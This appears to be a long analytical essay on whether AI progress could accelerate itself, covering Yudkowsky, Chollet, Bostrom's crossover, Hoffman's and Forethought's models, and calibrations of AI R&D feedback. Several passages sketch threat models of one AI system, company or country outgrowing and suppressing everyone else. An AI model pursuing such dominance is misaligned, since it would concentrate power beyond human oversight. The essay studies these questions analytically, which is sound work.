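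### Why the gains might stay in one place

If AI systems share their improvements, AI-driven progress can keep accelerating without any single system doing most of the work. Yudkowsky argued that they mostly wouldn't share them. In 2008, AI projects used such different designs that they could exchange raw data but not what their programs had learned from it. Even two copies of the same program would store what they learned about apples in incompatible forms if each saw its first apple separately. He thought changes to an AI's own code would be even harder to sell, because they would fit only the AI that wrote them.

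An AI's rivals can catch up if improvements spread easily, but otherwise the AI may keep moving further ahead. Yudkowsky gives an example of each. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could import knowledge that richer countries already had. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so early humans kept moving further ahead of them.

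Faster growth also makes a given head start more valuable. If capability doubles every six months, a leader seven days ahead is about 3 per cent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every day, the same leader is 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky thought a leader might use such a gap to stop its competitors from growing.

Yudkowsky's argument that incompatible designs would keep improvements local looks much weaker today. Most leading language models use variants of the transformer, so a training method that works for one often works for others. Developers can also train one model on another's answers. Improvements now stay local mainly because companies keep their best methods, trained models and experiment records to themselves. But employees take secrets with them when they change jobs, and rivals discover the same things independently, so the gains should stay in one place for less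 time than Yudkowsky expected.

He considered that AIs might trade improvements freely, so that each got most of its progress from outside. He thought they would still leave humans behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. In that case no single system would outweigh everyone else, but most of the progress from everyone else would come from other AIs.

### One better mind or many ordinary ones

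The outside world's most obvious advantage is its size. Humanity performs about a hundred trillion trillion operations a second, by a simple count that multiplies seven billion people by a hundred billion neurons each, a thousand connections per neuron and a hundred signals a second. Yudkowsky argues that only a tiny part of this goes into any one scientific problem, because most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know, sleep, do paperwork and work on other questions.

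To use invented numbers, if 100,000 AI researchers each spent a quarter of their time thinking about their work, they would equal 25,000 brains working non-stop. By a simple count of operations, one brain matches about ten current AI chips, so 250,000 chips would match them all. The largest AI companies can afford that many. This assumes that software uses each operation as well as a brain does, but software may use it better. Yudkowsky points out that a chess program running on 2.8 billion operations a second was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov, whose brain performed over a million times as many.

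However, some of the people left out of this count make the chips, and others grow food for the chipmakers. Yudkowsky expected Hanson to ask why an AI wouldn't also have to spend most of its effort supporting itself. He answered that an AI far ahead of its rivals could earn enough to support itself with a small part of its computing power. The AI could then pay for the outside world's work, but it would still depend on that work.

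He also argues that people lose much of their combined ability because they can communicate only through speech and writing. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Strong young players coordinated the crowd, and it played far better than its best members could have alone. But its members could not copy their understanding of a position directly to one another, and Kasparov won after four months.

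The Kasparov game is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the evidence was substantially weakened because Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions during the game. The crowd was also a poor model of an economy, because thousands of people voting on the same move have little division of labour, while chip makers and their suppliers each do things the others can't.

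Yudkowsky's other example is science. He thought it had changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He admitted, though, that he knew most fields only from a distance. If bureaucracy and rivalry are to blame, a single AI with many copies might avoid the problem. But if discoveries have to come one after another, or keep getting harder, extra copies would help as little as extra scientists did. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks human institutions are the more likely cause.

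### Chollet's case for civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network software, argued the opposite in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He said a person's intelligence comes mostly from tools, language and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago never learned to read, and children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. No individual has designed a mind greater than their own, and Chollet wrote that "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". He expected such AIs to contribute to civilisation as people do, but he didn't expect any of them to be able to build a better AI alone.

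Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. So a single system can sometimes do better than civilisation, and Chollet needs to explain why designing AI is different from playing Go.

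One plausible explanation is that a Go program can play millions of games and find out who won each one at almost no cost, while AI researchers often need expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero also didn't improve its own learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had written, so in Yudkowsky's terms the optimiser stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can overtake humanity's accumulated knowledge of a subject, but not that a system can take over its own development.

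Chollet also inferred too much from the limits of exceptional people. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, not one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Chollet claimed that human brains had never been an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be fifty times as fast if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. This guess allows for a large loss to other bottlenecks.

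Chollet said that recent science had progressed at a steady pace despite its growing resources. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this but again blamed human bureaucracy. Chollet's point about upbringing also applies to language models, which learn from human writing. But their training takes only months and gives them much of the culture that Chollet said an isolated mind would lack.

In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compared gaining intelligence to making a ball rounder, with little left to gain once it is nearly a perfect sphere. If he is right, there is a limit to how good one mind can get, but there could still be many copies of it, thinking very fast.

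### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky often pointed out that humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, although human and chimpanzee brains have much the same layout. Human brains are only about four times as large, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. If such a modest change to a brain made so much difference, a further change might produce a mind that leaves humans just as far behind.

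Yudkowsky also looks at why human brains grew. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, better wiring would have led to smaller brains that did the same job with less energy. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used. But the benefit was more surviving children, perhaps because cleverer people were better at outwitting rivals or learning from their elders. We can't infer from this how much a better mind would gain at research.

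The case for culture is that humans leapt ahead because they could talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing. If the leap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, it could happen only once, so a cleverer AI couldn't repeat it. Yudkowsky, who sets out this objection at length, replies that humans may be barely past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since we still can't copy a skill from one brain to another. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

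The Moon landing can't show whether human brains or human culture matters more, because it required both. Chimpanzees can't learn algebra from human culture, and humans wouldn't have invented it without culture. For AI, it matters more whether the next gain would come from better minds or better sharing. If it comes from better minds, whoever designs the best model gets the gain. If it comes from better sharing, one company could still get it, because thousands of copies of its model could pool their discoveries and form a fast-moving culture of their own. So even if culture explains most of the human advantage, the outside world won't necessarily contribute most of the progress in AI.

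The comparison may also mislead us by placing chimpanzees, humans and AI on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI can be outstanding overall and still fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If research includes some of those tasks, people will still have to do them, and the time they take will limit the speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes.

### Copying, speed and shared memory

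Software has some advantages over people even if our understanding of intelligence never improves. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while starting another copy of a trained model takes minutes. Each copy also starts with knowledge from most fields that people have written about.

Speed is harder to assess. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors perform billions of sequential steps. But faster thinking speeds up research only if thinking is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether work stops at night. If a laboratory closes so that its staff can sleep, the researchers are the bottleneck. Astronomers book every minute on a large telescope, so their bottleneck is equipment. AI companies run their computers day and night, so by this test equipment already seems to be the bottleneck in AI research too. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms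 to matter much more than faster hardware.

| Advantage | Would a well-funded rival have it too? |
|---|---|
| Copying a trained model | Yes, as far as its chips allow |
| Thinking faster than people | Yes, on similar chips |
| Starting with most written knowledge | Yes, except for other companies' private records |
| Pooling what the copies learn at work | Only from its own copies |

The first three advantages help AI systems outweigh human researchers, but not other AI systems. Pooled experience could help one system outweigh the others, because it grows with use and a company can keep it private. If 10,000 copies each spend a day on different experiments, the project gains 10,000 days of experience, and its rivals see none of it. But the copies need a way to combine what they have learned, which Yudkowsky thought would be difficult even for programs with identical code. They can write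 notes for one another, but that is the same slow method of communication he thought held humans back. The company can also use their experience to train a successor, and every copy of the successor then shares it, but this takes a full generation time.

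## When would a system contribute more to itself than the outside world does?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point after which an AI system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. He argues that growth beyond that point would probably be explosive.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom starts with two quantities. *Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement. The system's intelligence, I, then grows at the rate

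dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance

These quantities have no agreed units, so Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative. Recalcitrance can change as the work goes on. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, starts easy with the corners and edges, gets harder, and becomes easy again near the end because few gaps remain.

The effort comes from the system itself, the project and the outside world:

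O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The last term counts only the help that arrives during the project, not the tools and knowledge it starts with. The outside world's share therefore depends partly on how long the project takes. A one-month project can use hardly any of the new chips and published research that would become available during a ten-year project.

Crossover comes when the system contributes more to its own improvement than its project's staff and the outside world combined. Bostrom doesn't expect a sharp crossover, because the system may overtake outside researchers at one task after another.

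Adding up the three terms assumes that one kind of effort can replace another. If progress needs both new algorithms and new chips, and the system can design only algorithms, then the system and the chip makers are complements, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one to contribute more than the other. Bostrom partly deals with this by requiring the system to dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". By that standard, a system that did all the programming wouldn't have reached crossover if progress still depended on other people's chip designs.

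The answer also depends on what we count as the system. Bostrom suggests that if two AIs improve each other, we could treat them as parts of one larger system. Two rival companies' models could then together be past crossover, even if each got most of its improvements from the other.

### What changes at crossover

Before crossover, effort grows mainly because people see that the system is promising and hire more researchers and buy more computers. After crossover, most of the effort comes from the system and grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, its ability grows exponentially.

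Bostrom gets faster growth when recalcitrance falls as ability rises. He supposes that people working at a steady rate double the system's ability every 18 months, and that at crossover the system starts to contribute as much as they do. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and the system's ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

This assumes that steady human effort would keep doubling the system's ability. Bostrom based the 18 months on Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with progress in software. But he conceded in a note that the chip industry's investment and workforce had also grown, so constant effort had not produced improvement that fast from chips alone.

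In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works out that if recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, a system that does all of its own research improves by the same amount every year. A system could therefore pass crossover without an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around human level, partly because unused resources would be available to an AI that could use them. It might quickly read the whole internet, or its builders might buy far more computers once they saw what it could do. In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) asked why developers wouldn't have used these resources already. Her doubt has since proved right for language models. They learned from much of the internet while still well below human level at most tasks, and companies bought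 huge numbers of chips to train them.

Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a reason recalcitrance might rise. When he wrote it, AI systems were far less intelligent than the people improving them, but an AI past crossover would have to improve something as intelligent as itself, which is usually harder. This argument is weaker for systems that learn through training, because engineers can train a better model without understanding every detail of the current one.

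### Research with other aims

The outside world has far more researchers than any one project, but as Bostrom points out, most of them aren't working on the project's system. In rare cases, a project may have more of the relevant capability than everyone else combined. His example is the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

As Tomasik replied with his Watson example, whether the project's own staff are enough depends on how many people a given advance needs. Suppose a project has 1,000 researchers. If a successor takes 2,000 person-years of new work, they can build it alone in two years. If it takes 200,000, they would need two centuries, so they will have to rely mostly on work done elsewhere.

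Outside researchers can also help a project without meaning to, as Google's researchers helped OpenAI by publishing the transformer. Bostrom's definition counts this help, since it includes any outside work that the project can use. His argument is therefore stronger for companies whose rivals keep their methods secret than in a field where researchers publish most of what they find.

### How long crossover takes

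An example shows how much the answer depends on what everyone else is doing. Let W be the effort that the project's staff and the outside world put into the system, and let I be the effort the system puts into itself. They start at W = 100 and I = 5. The system spends all its ability on self-improvement, recalcitrance is constant, and I grows at the rate

dI/dt = k(W + I)

with k equal to 10 per cent a year. At first, I grows by 10.5 units a year, and the system's own work accounts for only 0.5 of them.

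If W stays at 100, total effort grows by 10 per cent a year, compounding continuously. The system's contribution equals the outside world's when total effort has risen from 105 to 200, which takes ln(200/105)/0.1, or about 6.4 years.

If W also grows, at a rate g, the ratio r = I/W is easier to follow. It changes at the rate k + (k − g)r. If k and g are both 10 per cent, the second term is zero and the ratio rises by 0.1 a year, so it goes from 0.05 to 1 in 9.5 years.

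If W grows by 30 per cent a year, the ratio rises but levels off at k/(g − k), which is one half. The system's share of total effort never exceeds a third, so crossover never happens. Crossover also never happens at any other growth rate of at least 2k, which here is 20 per cent a year.

| Growth of W | Crossover | W after 10 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 years | 100 | 185 |
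| 10 per cent a year | 9.5 years | 272 | 285 |
| 30 per cent a year | Never | 2,009 | 882 |

After ten years, the system that will never reach crossover is the most capable of the three, because it gets the most help.

Crossover also brings no sudden change in this example. With W constant, the system's yearly gain rises gradually from 10.5 units at the start to 20 at crossover. Its percentage growth rate falls the whole time, from 210 per cent a year at the start to 20 per cent at crossover, and then towards 10 per cent. To get an explosion, we would have to add falling recalcitrance, as Bostrom did.

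### Fast growth without crossover

Grace argued that even the fastest growth doesn't imply crossover. A huge AI project might still trade with the rest of society and get most of its improvements from other people's innovations. The rest of society would include other AI projects, which might be growing just as fast, and AI might be speeding up every other industry that depends on labour.

The 30 per cent case would arise if the outside effort came from two equally capable rivals and all three systems could use one another's results. Each would receive two units of outside effort for every unit of its own, so all three would grow by 30 per cent a year. With one such rival, the system would grow by 20 per cent a year and contribute exactly half of the effort, which is why the limit is 2k. If the rivals kept all their results secret, each system would be far past crossover but would grow by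 only 10 per cent a year.

Grace thought Bostrom's argument was too qualitative to show that a project would ever contribute as much to itself as the world does. She accepted that interest and investment would increase as an AI approached human level, but many projects attract more investment without starting to supply most of their own inputs. She wanted to know how much the effort would grow and how much would be enough for crossover, since at least one of these numbers would have to be unusual.

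Grace used Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its staff spend a couple of minutes a day on searches, about 0.5 per cent of their working time, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, which is an elasticity of 0.005. If Google also drove its employees to work, fed them and organised their thoughts, and improved all of these services by 10 per cent, they might become nearly 10 per cent more productive. Grace would then say that Google had reached crossover.

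Her Google test is easier to pass than Bostrom's because she asks whether a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and the project includes its staff. The work of Google's staff would therefore count towards crossover, whereas Bostrom's test treats it as outside help. So an AI company could pass her test long before its AI system passed Bostrom's.

Another contributor to the discussion noticed that Bostrom measures the takeoff against fixed standards. He defines strong superintelligence as far more capable than all of humanity in 2014, but crossover depends on how much everyone else is contributing at the time. If humanity keeps improving, an AI could become strongly superintelligent before reaching crossover. In the 30 per cent case, the system matches everyone else's original effort of 100 after about four years, but by then the others are contributing more than three times as much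 as it is.

### Private improvement or trade

An AI can choose how much to depend on everyone else. Hall argued that it would do best to specialise and buy the rest of what it needs, but it might instead put most of its effort into improvements it keeps to itself. In Hoffman's model of this choice, the AI's intelligence depends on software, S, which only the AI can improve, and hardware, H, which it has to buy. It divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware.

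To find the best split, suppose the AI starts with very little of either and always spends a share A of its effort on software. Its stock of software is then proportional to A, and its stock of hardware to 1 − A. If its intelligence increases with S^α × H^β, where α and β measure how much software and hardware matter, it should choose the A that makes A^α × (1 − A)^β as large as possible. The answer is

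A = α / (α + β)

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on each. If software matters three times as much, it should spend three quarters of its effort on software.

Higher wages or cheaper hardware wouldn't change how much of its time the AI should spend trading, because each multiplies the amount of hardware it can buy by a factor that doesn't depend on how it splits its time. So a booming economy would make the AI grow faster without changing that split.

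The model assumes that the AI is too small a customer to affect prices. If it bought a large part of the world's chips, it would push the price up. If the price rose in proportion to the amount it bought, four times the money would buy only twice the hardware. Hardware spending would then count for half as much in the formula. An AI that had split its effort equally between hardware and software should then spend two thirds of it on software, so a dominant AI has more reason than a small one to work alone.

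Investors can also pay for the hardware. Hoffman notes that with enough borrowed money, the AI could stop earning and spend all of its effort on software. Leading AI companies are partly in this position, since investors have paid for much of their computing power. The hardware still comes from outside, whoever pays for it. If we credit the AI with everything it buys, it can reach crossover by earning a lot of money, but if we credit the chip makers, an AI that spends half its effort on trade may depend on them for as long as it keeps growing.

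Hoffman's result also depends on AIs keeping their software private. If they shared or licensed their improvements, anyone with enough money could assemble a leading AI, and he thinks a single winner would then be unlikely.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs never changes. The United States, which produces about eight times as much as Britain, would always do so. But if AI and robots could do every kind of work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output. Forethought argues that bigger economies would then grow faster, although it acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

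When growth accelerates, a country that stays a fixed time ahead of another becomes larger relative to it. Suppose output grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so that it follows the curve Y = 1/(k(T − t)) and would become infinite at time T if physical limits didn't stop it. A second country follows the same curve one year behind. Ten years before T, the leader's economy is 10 per cent larger. One year before T it is twice as large, and five weeks before T it is about eleven times as large.

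However, countries that trade with one another may grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would start with about three quarters and outgrow the United States. Forethought therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

It considers this possible. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of the rest of the world's output to eight thirds of it, or about 70 per cent of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

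No country makes everything it needs, and chip production depends on specialised companies in several countries. Forethought accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very costly, but argues that a leader might choose it anyway. If every country's output fell by two thirds, the leader would keep its share of world output and could then outgrow the others. It might not even have to stop trading, because the threat could be enough to win favourable terms. The assumption of equal losses favours the leader, though. A leader that depended on a few foreign factories for its chips might lose much more than other countries did.

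Forethought finds the objection about copying more convincing. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. AI companies also learn from one another. Forethought says the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. It also says OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build when it announced its o1 model with a chart showing how performance rose with computing power.

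A leading country would also find it hard to keep its technology at home. Its AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, American AI might teach workers in Germany to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short term. Forethought thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

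How much followers gain from copying the leader's products depends on whether AI or human engineers do the work. Followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's can use it to take new products apart and work out how to make them. If they have to rely on human engineers, a copy that takes a year to develop will be badly out of date when the leader's economy doubles every few months.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world, though Forethought considers it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour after adjusting for quality. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and factories, before a rival caught up. If the company started with $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine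 months, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else.

That growth rate is far faster than Forethought's estimate that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI could do all human work. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years. Forethought later said faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had first improved very rapidly. The rest of the world could also defeat the plan well before the end by copying the company's technology. After six months the company would have $64 trillion of capital, which the rest of the world could match by converting a sixth of its own capital to the same technology.

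## How strong must the feedback be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration?

Nobody can use Bostrom's equation to calculate when AI progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration, because effort and recalcitrance have no agreed units. Economists have a similar equation for research in general, and they can estimate most of its terms from data. With AI added, their equation implies that progress sustains its own acceleration only if each improvement leads to further improvements that are at least as large in percentage terms.

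### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research improves technology. Applied to AI, the technology is algorithmic efficiency, A, and the work that goes into improving it is research effort, R. Efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time often try the same things, so if λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and algorithms have already become four times as efficient, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

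The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

Efficiency can still grow at a constant rate if research effort keeps growing. How fast efficiency grows relative to effort depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the *return to research*. If λ and β are both 0.5, the return is 1, and a field that triples its research effort every year also triples its efficiency every year. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

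### What AI adds

With AI, research effort can grow without more people. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each of these steps has an elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can sustain its own acceleration if the three multiply to more than one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

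If the product is 1.2, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds enough research effort to support a further gain of 1.2 per cent, so growth speeds up. If the product is exactly one, growth stays constant, and if it is less than one, growth slows down unless outside inputs keep increasing. People may still do much of the research in this model, because the condition only assumes that their number stays the same.

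AI can contribute a lot to progress even when the product is below one. Suppose the product is 0.6, and growth in staff and chips alone would raise algorithmic efficiency by 40 per cent a year. Each gain then leads to further gains 60 per cent as large, and growth settles at 100 per cent a year, because 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The feedback accounts for more than half of this growth, but progress would still slow if staff and chips stopped growing. An AI system could therefore pass something like Bostrom's crossover long before its progress could sustain itself.

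### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. One point is a fairly small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

Among past models, tripling training compute added about seven points, so each point took about 15 per cent more compute. The paper assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, so each point also takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

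Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips. The return to research is therefore about 1, so making algorithms 15 per cent better takes about 15 per cent more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each new point has to supply that extra effort, which means Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

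The paper's estimate of the actual effect is about 9 per cent per point. It covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen increases of 9 per cent multiply productivity by four. Sixteen increases of 15 per cent would have multiplied it by more than nine.

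The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average may be well below 9 per cent. But an average doesn't show whether the effect has changed recently. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

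The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several published estimates of this rate, and the table gives the threshold for four of them, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42 per cent |
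| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 10 times (all of model development) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If the highest estimate is right, an effect of 9 per cent per point would be enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

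The paper's formula based on spending shares suggests that the feedback is weaker. Even with γ at 0.3, the highest value in the paper, one more point would raise research effort by 15 per cent only if a company spent half its research budget on running AI. However, the 0.3 figure comes from combining two older studies that used different tasks and models.

A METR note (2026) by two of the same researchers calls the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. That is plausible, but the numbers are too rough to tell how close those systems are.

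### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the capabilities that help AI research *narrow* and those that raise output in the wider economy *broad*, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 0.2 per cent faster, so the feedback loop sustains itself. If the same rise also makes further efficiency gains 0.3 per cent less useful for broad capabilities, broad progress slows even as narrow progress accelerates.

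The acceleration could be narrow because some work is much easier to check than other work. A program that trains a model faster is easy to recognise, so AI can try many versions and learn from the results. But it may take months to find out whether a business decision was good, and there may be little data to learn from. The paper therefore says a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Narrow research could still produce something with wide uses, such as a method that lets models learn new skills from far fewer examples.

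The distinction also complicates the calibration, because the ECI doesn't measure how good models are at AI research. A model that scores one point higher than its predecessor could be much more useful to researchers, or hardly more useful.

### Growth spurts

Even narrow progress may accelerate only for a while, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts to stall when AI can improve only one of two processes that training requires.

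A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. If the code for some calculation already runs at half the maximum possible speed, perfect code would only double its speed. AI might reach that limit quickly. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go, so how long a spurt lasts depends on which kind of algorithm AI is working on.

There is some evidence that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results are weak evidence because they come from a single run. A more capable successor might also find improvements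 that the earlier system missed, so progress could speed up again with each generation.

### If AI did all the research

The 9 per cent estimate describes companies where people still do much of the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson look at a later stage, assuming that AI does all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays the same. They ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

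In their example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more papers because ideas get harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how many more it takes.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
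|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if the number grows by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers doubles each time, which corresponds to a return to research of 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If it triples, progress slows down. If it grows by only half, progress speeds up so much that an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, and Ord points out that growth towards infinity would also require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

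In the condition above, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, so the other two elasticities multiply to one and only the return matters. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, they multiply to just under 0.6 because today's companies get less than twice as much research out of AI that is twice as efficient. The two papers are compatible because feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough once AI does all the research.

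Forethought estimates the return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, the best estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For chess programs, it is 0.8. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7 per cent, which gives a return of 4.

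Eth and Davidson arrive at a range of about 1 to 4 after adjusting upward for improvements that the studies didn't measure, such as entirely new abilities and better ways of using a trained model. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from a time when researchers had more computing power every year. They think software progress would probably outpace the growth in the research it requires, but the range includes many values at which it wouldn't. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and together they affect the estimate more than the measurements do.

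Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates of the return by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise.

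Progress could be very fast even if it didn't sustain its own acceleration. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. But if the first doubling after full automation takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. Forethought thinks this might be comparable to a year of recent progress from software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

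### If people keep some of the work

Acceleration may not require AI to do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which AI takes over more and more research tasks, but people always keep some. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute for running AI stay constant.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute.

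If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work holds it back. Suppose L researchers do everything that AI can't, and AI can do a share α of the tasks. However much compute AI has, research effort can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with its fivefold limit when AI does 80 per cent of the tasks. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, that limit rises to about 62 times. The true value is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers when they estimated how well labour and compute can replace each other.

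If AI takes on new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, its compute has to cover more work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run AI that does the work of 500 more. The company can't do more than 1,500 people's work, even if AI can do almost every task. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI therefore has to take on new tasks and become more efficient, both fast enough. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns have to exceed 1.

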